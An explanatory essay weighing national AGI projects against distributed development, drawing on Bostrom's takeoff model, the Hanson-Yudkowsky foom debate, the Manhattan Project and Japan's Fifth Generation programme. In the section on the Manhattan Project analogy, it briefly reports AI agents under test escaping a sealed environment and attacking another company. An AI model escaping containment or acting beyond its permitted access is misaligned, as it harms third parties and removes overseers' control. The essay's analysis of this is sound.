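# National AI projects and distributed development: which would concentrate advanced AI capability?

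## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several organisations, most of them private companies in the United States and China, are trying to build one, and they compete for researchers, chips and customers. Some politicians and researchers want a government to take over this work as a single national programme, usually modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States. Supporters expect such a programme to reach AGI first, while critics worry about how much power it would concentrate. Both tend to assume that centralising development would produce a capability nobody else has, but this is less certain than it seems.

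The outcome in question is localised capability, in which one project has advanced AI and no other has anything comparable. Two routes could lead to it.

Pooling occurs when a state, or a group of states, deliberately brings researchers, chips, money or secrets held by several organisations under one direction. The result is a centralised project if one state directs it, or a consortium if the members stay separate and share only costs, results or control.

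Organic concentration occurs when distributed development, in which independent organisations choose their own methods and compete, leaves one of them far ahead through market forces and technical advantage, without anyone planning it. The most obvious of these forces is rising cost. Fewer and fewer firms can pay to train frontier systems (the most capable of the day), though more than one may remain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, offers a simple test. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second developer can take half the market and still cover its costs. For example, if training costs $10 billion and the market yields $25 billion, two equal firms would each receive $12.5 billion. The test somewhat overstates the second developer's prospects,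 because the two firms would also undercut each other's prices and shrink their combined revenue.

### Faster, ahead, and ahead for long

Arguments about national projects often fail to distinguish between a project being faster than it would otherwise have been, being ahead of its rivals, and staying ahead.

Suppose a country's companies would reach AGI in six years, and pooling them into one centralised project cuts this to four. This gain in speed may not give the country much of a lead, meaning the time a rival needs to match what the front-runner can do now. If a rival on the same six-year path is alarmed, pools its own labs and also reaches AGI in four years, neither country is ahead. If the rival carries on as before, the centralised project gets there two years before the rival was due to, but its lead may be much shorter than that, because the rival might steal the finished system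 or learn from watching the project which methods work. The lead could also grow if the front-runner's AI speeds up its research.

Pooling can most obviously add computing power. If chips that several companies run separately were put under one direction, they could carry out a larger training run than any of the companies could manage alone. Researchers could combine the secrets they had kept from one another, and the labs would stop repeating one another's failed experiments. Forethought also lists access to the highest grade of government security, which affects how long a lead lasts.

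The drawbacks of centralising are harder to measure. Labs that duplicate each other's work also try different approaches, and a centralised project that chooses the wrong one has no domestic competitor to copy. It also has less reason to hurry. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. It adds that China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal American models, or trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought leaves open whether centralising would lengthen or shorten the American lead.

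### Bostrom on how far ahead is far enough

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has when its technological and other advantages are sufficient for complete world domination. A project could have such an advantage without using it. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, while it alone had atomic weapons, but it did not set out to rule the world with them.

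He compares the leader's lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, his term for the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, a system that greatly surpasses the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. For six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union raced, he very roughly estimates the lead at 49 months (the fission bomb), 36 (the fusion bomb), 4 (satellite launch), 1 (human spaceflight), 4 (the intercontinental missile) and 60 (missiles whose warheads hit separate targets). If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project finishes before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, the outcome also depends on how the pace changes during the takeoff.

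Bostrom gives an example in which a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point past which the system does more to improve itself than all the people working on it, and three more months of faster progress to finish. The leader finishes in month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The leader wins even though the two takeoffs overlap for six months.

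The reasoning rests on a schematic equation. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*, where *O* = *O*(system) + *O*(project) + *O*(world)

Pooling resources in one project increases that project's capability, partly by drawing people and machines away from the rest of the world. Bostrom cites the Manhattan Project as a rare case in which one project had more relevant capability than the rest of the world combined.

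In one of his illustrations, recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and capability doubles every 18 months while humans do the work. After the crossover, the growth rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*, where *c* is the constant human effort and *I* is the system's capability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months from the crossover. Under the same equation, a follower six months behind has not yet grown fourfold when the leader reaches a thousandfold.

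These assumptions are not based on measurements. Bostrom offers the figures only as illustrations and admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve near human level. He also notes that followers can shorten a leader's lead by copying its work. But a lab that falls too far behind may no longer understand the frontier well enough to imitate it, which he compares to a cyclist dropping too far back to be sheltered by the riders in front.

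Bostrom distinguishes the number of people who build the winning system from the number who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, but it was controlled by the military under a government that answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. He could not say whether the winning AI project would be large, and he did not rule out a lone hacker, though the cost of frontier training has since made that very unlikely. He also expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. If he is right, the two routes can combine, with competition producing the leading project and the state then taking it over.

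### Could one team outrun the world?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had debated the same scenario in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

Hanson opened by asking whether anyone would invest in an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team was years ahead and had the right idea, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, without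 having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson explains this by arguing that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. In his view, the strength of a loop depends on how directly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement, and an AI that rewrites itself has a far tighter loop than a team whose brains stay the same. He also argued that the gains would stay local, because AI programs of the time had such different internal designs that nobody could buy learned knowledge and plug it in. A programmer could buy raw data, but the program had to redo the learning. Improvements to code would face the same barrier. AIs able to translate across designs would already be able to do AI research, so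 the takeoff would not depend on their trading first.

This part of Yudkowsky's argument is out of date. Most frontier language models now share the same basic design, and developers can train one model on another's outputs, so knowledge moves between systems more easily than he supposed. His point about the feedback loop does not depend on this part.

They also differed over secrecy. Yudkowsky held that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was hard, but that people had done such things before.

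In 2014, Hanson returned to the question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a reply to Bostrom. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many well-honed parts, so there is no one place to improve it. He suggested that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming might have imagined a blacksmith forging one in his workshop. Hanson could not see how a single small project would innovate faster than everyone else combined.

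In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team would only have to beat the parts of the world that mattered, such as its armies. Christiano conceded that a sudden change in the value of different resources could have a similar effect, raising a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%, but he didn't think this was too likely. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the inference that gradual progress rules out domination.

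Hanson's objection is strongest against a small team, and a centralised project would not be small. A project with a share *s* of the relevant resources matches everyone else combined if it uses them (1 − *s*)/*s* times as productively. A project with a thousandth of the resources would have to be 999 times as productive, while one with a third would have to be only twice as productive. So a project that starts with a large share needs a much smaller foom. This calculation is crude, since research output does not rise in proportion to spending. The share *s* must also be measured against the whole world's resources, because merging one country's labs takes nothing away from a foreign rival.

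### When money can buy speed

Whether extra resources would help at all is a separate question. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, illustrate it with an example from physics. If the American government had spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. The basic science was immature, and no one had yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, so the government could not have known what to spend the money on.

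Levin and Maas describe the difference in terms of a research problem's surface area, meaning how far it can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. Progress on a problem with a small surface area depends on a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each building on the last, so hiring a thousand more scientists does little. The surface area grows as theory improves, and at some point the problem reaches what they call the runway, the stage at which it is understood well enough for a very large engineering effort to finish it much sooner. They envisage a project 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones, which would shorten the work from more than a decade to perhaps three and a half years (the Manhattan Project's time) or eight at most (Apollo's). At its peak, each programme cost about 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to roughly $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas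 wrote.

They then set out three scenarios for AGI:

- The runway lies ahead. More basic research has to come first, and no one yet has a plan that engineers could carry out.
- The field is already on the runway, perhaps without knowing it. This would be so if existing methods needed only more data, larger models and more compute (computing power).
- No runway ever appears. A last theoretical discovery, cheap to put into practice, suddenly makes AGI possible with technology that already exists, and a giant project would have had nothing to push on.

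Levin and Maas thought the first most likely. They doubted the third because comparable projects, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, all required large-scale engineering. This is weak evidence because they drew their comparisons from a list of megaprojects, which would never include a problem solved cheaply by one idea.

Levin and Maas based their case against the second scenario on conditions in 2020. Almost no leading lab claimed to have a full plan for AGI, none had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret state project. Their judgement should be applied only to 2020, and at least the funding sign has since reversed. They named a sharp rise in a lab's funding as a hint that it had found ways to use the money. The other signs they listed were a set of sub-problems that would add up to AGI, a known relation between inputs and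 results, several approaches that people can try in parallel, and quick feedback from experiments. Governments can misread such signs, as Levin and Maas think DARPA, the American military research agency, did in the 1980s with its Strategic Computing programme.

The runway explains when a big project would be faster, but it does much less to explain why that project would be ahead of its rivals. If one government can divide a problem among 10,000 engineers, competing companies can also divide it among themselves, and a plan clear enough to justify a sprint may be just as clear to a rival. Levin and Maas expect that once a state concludes it can sprint to AGI, it will suspect that the other side can too, which gives each a reason to start at once.

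### Four questions for every case

The cases that follow differ in almost everything, from physics to gene sequencing to the business of selling chatbots. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **Could the work be divided?** If the missing piece was an idea, more people and money would have bought little, whoever directed them.
2. **Did pooling add resources that competition would not have supplied?** A government that pays for what investors were about to pay for anyway has changed who is in charge, but it has not sped anything up. The test is what would have happened without the project, and for that the evidence is usually thin.
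3. **Was there a lead, and how long did it last?** Finishing first is not enough to show a long one. The United States and the Soviet Union put people into space about a month apart.
4. **What ended it?** Spies can end a lead, and so can published results, a rival's own crash programme, or a sponsor who stops paying. Better security helps against spies. It does nothing about a rival who, having seen that the thing is possible, works it out alone.

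## The Manhattan Project

By the end of the Second World War in 1945, the Manhattan Project had given the United States the atomic bomb, and no other country was close to having one. The project is a clear case of a state pooling resources and ending up as the only country with the resulting capability.

### What physicists knew by 1942

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might use this reaction to build a bomb.

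It was still unclear whether a bomb would need kilograms of uranium or tonnes. The most suitable material was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. In March 1940, two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that 1 to 10 kg of it might be enough. A British government committee concluded the following year that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the US government. Meanwhile, chemists in California made plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons and that could also fuel a bomb.

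By 1942 the hardest remaining problem was producing kilograms of materials that laboratories had made only in tiny amounts. Levin and Maas date a clear roadmap for the bomb to that year and therefore treat the project as the model of a sprint down a runway. Some of the science was still unproven. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, which grew out of one of the project's plants, the project authorised the chemical company DuPont to start design and construction one day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction.

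### Several methods at once

Uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to ordinary uranium, so engineers had to separate the two using a weight difference of about 1%. Gaseous diffusion forces a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules collect at the outside. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply. The alternative was to make plutonium in reactors, then called piles.

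On 23 May 1942, the scientific committee in charge of the research recommended pursuing all four methods as fast as possible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains that the committee couldn't identify a clear front-runner and didn't want to abandon any of them. In November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three to full scale without pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online copy of an official history.

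They came close to narrowing the choice further. Atomic Archive describes keen competition that autumn among the institutions working on the different methods. At one point the committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had pushed into the lead, but James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, talked it out of this. A few weeks later, a review committee favoured gaseous diffusion and wanted to keep the electromagnetic method in development, but Conant argued for building an electromagnetic plant as well.

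If the Manhattan Project had relied on a single method, it might have had no bomb by August 1945. Gaseous diffusion fell behind schedule because engineers struggled to make a barrier that worked. Other plants partly enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb before the electromagnetic plant carried out the last stage. In 1944, scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would detonate too early in the simple bomb design they had planned, so they had to develop a much more difficult one.

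The Manhattan Project guarded against choosing the wrong approach by paying for several and letting its own laboratories compete. It could do this because it had far more money than a normal research programme and a deadline that made waste acceptable. A centralised project with a tighter budget would be less able to fund alternatives in case its preferred approach failed.

### Control and priority

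A small Military Policy Committee took charge of the whole effort in September 1942. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, had executive charge, according to the committee's report in the National Security Archive. Companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, two other companies ran the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The project therefore pooled money, materials and authority without putting everyone in one organisation.

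The project's most important power was over scarce materials. The wartime government ranked all military orders by priority, and suppliers filled the highest first. According to the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, part of the army's internal history, officials kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating started at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But the project also had authority to assign AAA, the highest rating, to any order that justified it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, from 1965, Conant called getting this authority one of the project's turning points.

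The project could also draw on the government's property and legal powers. When copper ran short, the Treasury lent it more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind the magnets of the electromagnetic plant. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes how the government used wartime powers to acquire the three main sites, giving some residents only 30 days to leave. No company could have done either, and none was trying to build a bomb, so pooling added resources that competition would not have supplied.

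### Where the money went

President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December 1942, based on a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Monthly accounts from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson add up to about $1.3 billion for those years, nearly nine times as much.

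Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP. The monthly accounts show that the peak came in 1944, when the project spent $939 million, although the Congressional Research Service dates it to 1946. The project was still a small part of the war effort. The United States spent about three times as much on tanks, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

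Most of the money went into producing fissile material. Of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945, 63% went to Oak Ridge, 21% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

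The workforce shows the same pattern. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein finds that the number of contractors' employees peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, with at most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos and related sites. Because so many people quit (a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left in an average month), he estimates that about 485,000 people in total worked on the bomb before the war ended. This estimate is approximate because it assumes constant turnover.

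### Britain as the junior partner

The project was also a consortium, with Britain and Canada as junior partners. Britain had been ahead in 1941, and Roosevelt offered to run the work jointly that October. The British government responded coolly, partly because it believed it had little to gain. By the summer of 1942, it had changed its mind because of American spending. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain should merge its programme with the American one while it still had something to offer. Early in 1943, the Americans restricted the information they shared.

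Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), an official American history, says the British reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to work on the project.

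The partnership ended soon after the war. In August 1946, the United States passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned sharing atomic secrets with any other country. The partnership agreement had been so secret that the senators who wrote the law had not seen it. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. In 1948, it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, but full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

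Junior partners in an AI consortium could face the same problem. Britain had the most bargaining power while the Americans still needed its knowledge. Once they had learned it and built the factories, Britain had nothing comparable to withhold. A legislature could also easily override a promise between two leaders. Britain did keep the experience its scientists had gained, and William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos. A junior partner would be in a stronger position if a treaty guaranteed its access, or if it controlled something the leader needed throughout the project, such as a share of the machines.

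### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the early effort, but Germany never came close to building one. Its army concluded in 1942 that fission would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and the work continued as a modest research programme on roughly a thousandth of the US budget. According to the Department of Energy history, the Germans were little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. German physicists made some scientific mistakes, but Wellerstein thinks these matter much less than Germany never having moved from the laboratory to industrial production.

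Germany is a useful but imperfect comparison for the effect of pooling. It had excellent physicists and an early start but lacked the factories. It was also under heavy bombing and short of materials, so it might have failed even if it had tried.

The United States had no real competitor in the race to build the bomb. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) accepts that the scientists were right to press for a crash programme, given what they knew in 1942, but argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for one. The Allies did not learn how little the Germans had achieved until late 1944, when most of the project's factories had already been built.

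### How the lead ended

The first American test took place on 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, so the lead lasted 49 months. Groves had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, while Conant and Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, had predicted three or four. The United States also had few bombs for much of its monopoly, with only about a dozen in the middle of 1947.

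Espionage is the best known of several things that helped the Soviet Union catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and at least two other people there also spied for Moscow. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

The second was public knowledge that a bomb worked. Soviet physicists had been studying the problem on a small scale since 1943, but Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. A few days after the bombing, the United States published an official account of the project. It confirmed which methods had succeeded, though Wellerstein notes that it concentrated on physics that was no longer very secret and left out the engineering and metallurgy.

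The third was the Soviets' own effort. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to the Manhattan Project's. Even with a stolen design, they had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Their first large reactor started only in June 1948, and they had a working bomb 14 months later.

Comparing the three countries' programmes helps to show which of these mattered most.

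| Country | Start of full-scale effort | First test | Months taken | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | July 1945 | 31 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 48 | Stolen designs, and proof that a bomb worked |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 69 | Scientists who had worked on the American project, and proof that a bomb worked |

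The United States started without knowing whether a bomb was possible, yet it finished fastest because it spent the most. Britain had legitimate access to much of what the Soviet Union stole, but it had a smaller budget and took far longer. This suggests that industrial effort mattered most, although Hiroshima prompted the Soviet Union to make that effort. The comparison is imperfect because the starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, and Britain and the Soviet Union were both recovering from the war.

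Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. That fits with the Soviet test in 1951 of a bomb of its own design, which was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American bomb. Without spies, then, the American lead might have lasted five or six years. The Bulletin article points out that the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal, so the project that gave the United States its lead also helped its rival get the bomb sooner.

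### How well the comparison with AI holds

Officials and advisers now use the Manhattan Project as a model for AI development. An advisory commission recommended a similar programme to Congress in 2024, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Whether the comparison is sound depends on which features of the Manhattan Project an AI project would share.

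The Manhattan Project had one goal, and everyone could tell when it had succeeded. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with federal energy research after 1973, which had several, sometimes conflicting goals and achieved less. AGI is a much vaguer target than a bomb, and AI systems improve gradually and unevenly across many tasks. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the law and national security outlet Lawfare, makes this a central objection. Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, argue there that AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", so a country's advantage will depend on how widely it uses AI as well as on who invents it. If they are right, a project could reach its goal first and still not dominate its rivals.

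The physical bottleneck carries over better to AI. Advanced AI chips are scarce and expensive, and very few companies can make them, so a state that controlled enough of them could hold others back. But a bottleneck gives less protection against theft in AI than it did for the bomb. After Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. A trained AI model is a file, so someone who copies it has the finished product and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, although large-scale use would still require a great many.

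The biggest difference is the commercial market. The government was the bomb's only investor and only customer. AI companies raise private money and sell to millions of people, so a state that pooled them would be taking over an effort already under way. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, shows that the market also makes AI harder to guard. Nuclear states aim to keep their weapons safe, secure and under control, which the Pentagon calls surety, while AI companies depend on distributing their products quickly and widely. She cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A government project could change some of this if it stopped selling its models, but it would then lose the revenue and the feedback from users.

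Gibbons also compares the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike with AI company heads' sole authority to release a model. She finds both worrying, but the president at least answers to voters and can face impeachment, while the executives answer to investors. She wants oversight and regulation that cover every company. Her argument could also support a centralised project, which would put such decisions under an elected government. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for democratic control, however, because congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while knowing almost nothing about it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

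The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from Congress and most of its own workers, but not from the Soviet Union. Chessen and Martell think an AI project would be even worse at keeping secrets, because the methods have been spreading around the world since 2017. They think trying to lock up those methods would slow American progress. They also warn that secret, centralised development would concentrate power in the hands of a few. This could happen even if the secrecy failed, because the project's leaders could face few checks at home while rivals abroad learned most of its secrets.

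Chessen and Martell also fear that a secret military programme would make the public distrust AI, as they believe the association with weapons made it distrust nuclear power. They think an open race could favour China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. They accept, though, that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in computing power. They would prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would fund education, energy, security and research into alternatives to today's dominant AI designs. Such a programme might spread AI through the economy more effectively, but because that is its aim, it would be less likely to produce a capability that only one project has.

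Defenders of the analogy can reply that it was never meant to cover all these features. Levin and Maas agree with critics that AI research has been far more open than wartime physics. In their version, a state could secretly support private companies, and scientists could work in many locations rather than being isolated in the desert. They write that the essential similarities are "massive funding and strategic urgency".

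This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a very large project could reach AGI sooner, provided that the problem is ready for such a project. It is much weaker support for the claim that no one else would have AGI. The American monopoly lasted four years because rivals had to build an industry from almost nothing, with no commercial suppliers and no product they could easily copy. A defence based only on funding and urgency omits those conditions. The urgency also needs checking, since in 1942 it was based on a German programme that barely existed.

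## National AI programmes of the 1980s: Japan, the United States and Britain

In the 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain funded AI research when nobody knew how to build a generally intelligent machine. When the American government paid for atomic bomb factories, by contrast, physicists had already worked out roughly how a bomb would function. Japan started first, with the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, and the United States and Britain then set up programmes for fear of falling behind. None of the programmes produced a lead in AI, and today's systems come mainly from a line of research that these programmes mostly passed over.

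### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japanese computer makers had spent the 1960s and 1970s following American designs. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which steered much of the country's industrial policy, wanted them to take the lead. Engineers spoke of four generations of computers, built in turn from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and much denser chips. MITI's fifth generation would use the same dense chips but process information as logical statements divided among many processors.

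The American magazine *Creative Computing* (1984) gave the public a grander description, saying that the new machines would be intelligent and converse with people in natural language. In his *Report* (1992), the Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro recalled that the project was also expected to raise Japan's prestige and refute the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad.

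In April 1982, MITI set up a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under the engineer Kazuhiro Fuchi. Eight firms lent it researchers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, explains that this was unusual. In earlier joint projects, a small staff made plans and contracted the work out to individual companies, whereas most of ICOT's researchers worked full time in shared laboratories.

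The firms were unenthusiastic. MITI had expected them to contribute and proposed a budget about twice the final one, but they declined and the government paid for everything. The research had no obvious commercial use. The shared laboratories also made it hard for any one firm to steer the money towards its own products, or to profit from a result before the others did. Cusumano thought that only Mitsubishi, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much interest.

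*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. This was the largest budget of any Japanese joint computing project, but it was small compared with the industry's research spending. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that the project spent ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991, when ICOT had 90 researchers and another 500 people working for it under contract. Japan's electronics and communications equipment makers spent about ¥2,150 billion on research the year before, roughly 300 times as much. IBM alone spent $1.5 billion in 1982.

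Although the project had a central institute and a national plan, it pooled very few resources. The firms kept nearly all their money and engineers, and lent ICOT young staff who normally returned to them after a few years. The project did pay for research that none of the firms would have funded, since none was willing to contribute even to a shared effort.

### A computer built for logic

In logic programming, a person writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof that answers a question, rather than following steps the person has written out, as in ordinary programming. Suppose a program contains the facts that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Clara, and the rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. If someone asks who Clara's grandparent is, the computer searches for Clara's parent and finds Ben, then searches for Ben's parent and finds Anna.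 Each step is a logical inference, and ICOT measured the speed of its machines in inferences per second.

A realistic problem might involve a vast number of rules and many possible routes to an answer, so ICOT wanted hundreds of processors to work on different parts at once. Its designers believed that ordinary computers, which carried out one instruction at a time, would limit AI. They therefore decided to design special hardware, called parallel inference machines, with its own operating system and programming language.

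ICOT's researchers began with Prolog, a European logic-programming language. But Prolog's designers had intended it for computers that take one step at a time, and few programmers knew it. After some criticism, ICOT developed languages for parallel machines, ending with KL1. When several rules could apply, a KL1 program picks one and never returns to try the others. This made the work easier to spread across processors, but it removed the automatic search for alternative answers, which had been much of the appeal of logic programming.

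The plan was more flexible than its critics sometimes suggest. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the managers planned each of the three stages in detail only at the end of the one before, and based the budget on results. The first stage produced a workstation that ran logic programs one step at a time, the second connected such machines so that they could work in parallel, and the third produced full-scale prototypes. The project did change course by moving away from Prolog, but its managers assumed at every stage that logic programming was the right foundation.

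### What it achieved

The project's hardware reached the low end of its speed target. When the project began, a typical workstation could make about 100,000 inferences a second, and the planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion. ICOT and its partners built five models of parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel, one of several foreign researchers who assessed the project in June 1992, praised the gains from parallel processing in his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992). According to the report, parallelism allowed the machines to reach 100 million inferences a second, and it had been far from certain that speed would rise almost in proportion to the number of processors.

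The best demonstration was a program that proved mathematical theorems. ICOT says it ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. *Report on ICOT* (Stickel, 1992) describes how the program took three hours to solve an open problem that would have taken a single processor a month.

ICOT concluded that it had achieved its initial goal, but the New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japanese companies wanted. Watkins reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. In it, Fuchi remarks ruefully that people who had once called the project reckless now criticised it for falling short of its grand goals.

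Both verdicts are defensible because the project's goals were loose from the start. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) complained that "knowledge information processing", the project's phrase for what its computers would do, was vague and promised important advances towards AI but was non-committal about performance. Fuchi later told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the main goal was now parallel processing, not language comprehension. A project that can change its target in this way can report success without producing what its sponsors hoped for. The project met its precise speed target, but nobody knew how many inferences per second would make a machine intelligent.

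ICOT also built some 20 parallel applications, including one that predicted possible judgments in criminal cases from the penal code and past rulings. Edward Feigenbaum, who had warned Americans about the Japanese challenge in a widely read 1983 book, assessed the outcome with Howard Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). The project had met its hardware target, but Feigenbaum reports that the applications existed only as demonstrations, and that the lack of useful ones and the unfamiliar programming language disenchanted the manufacturers. MITI's own review committee praised the academic results but thought companies couldn't commercialise them within a few years.

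### Overtaken by ordinary computers

ICOT had written its main software in KL1, which at first ran only on its own machines, so other researchers could make little use of it. From 1993 to 1995, a smaller follow-on project adapted the software to ordinary Unix computers, which allows an unusually direct test of the special hardware. Uchida reports that the new version ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a commercial DEC machine without parallel processing. ICOT's prototypes had reached about 150 million. Even if that figure came from the model with 256 processors, each one contributed only about 0.6 million, a sixth of the DEC's speed. This comparison is rough, since the tests may have differed and processors working together lose some time communicating. But commercial general-purpose chips were already faster, per processor, than hardware a national project had spent a decade designing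 for this one kind of program.

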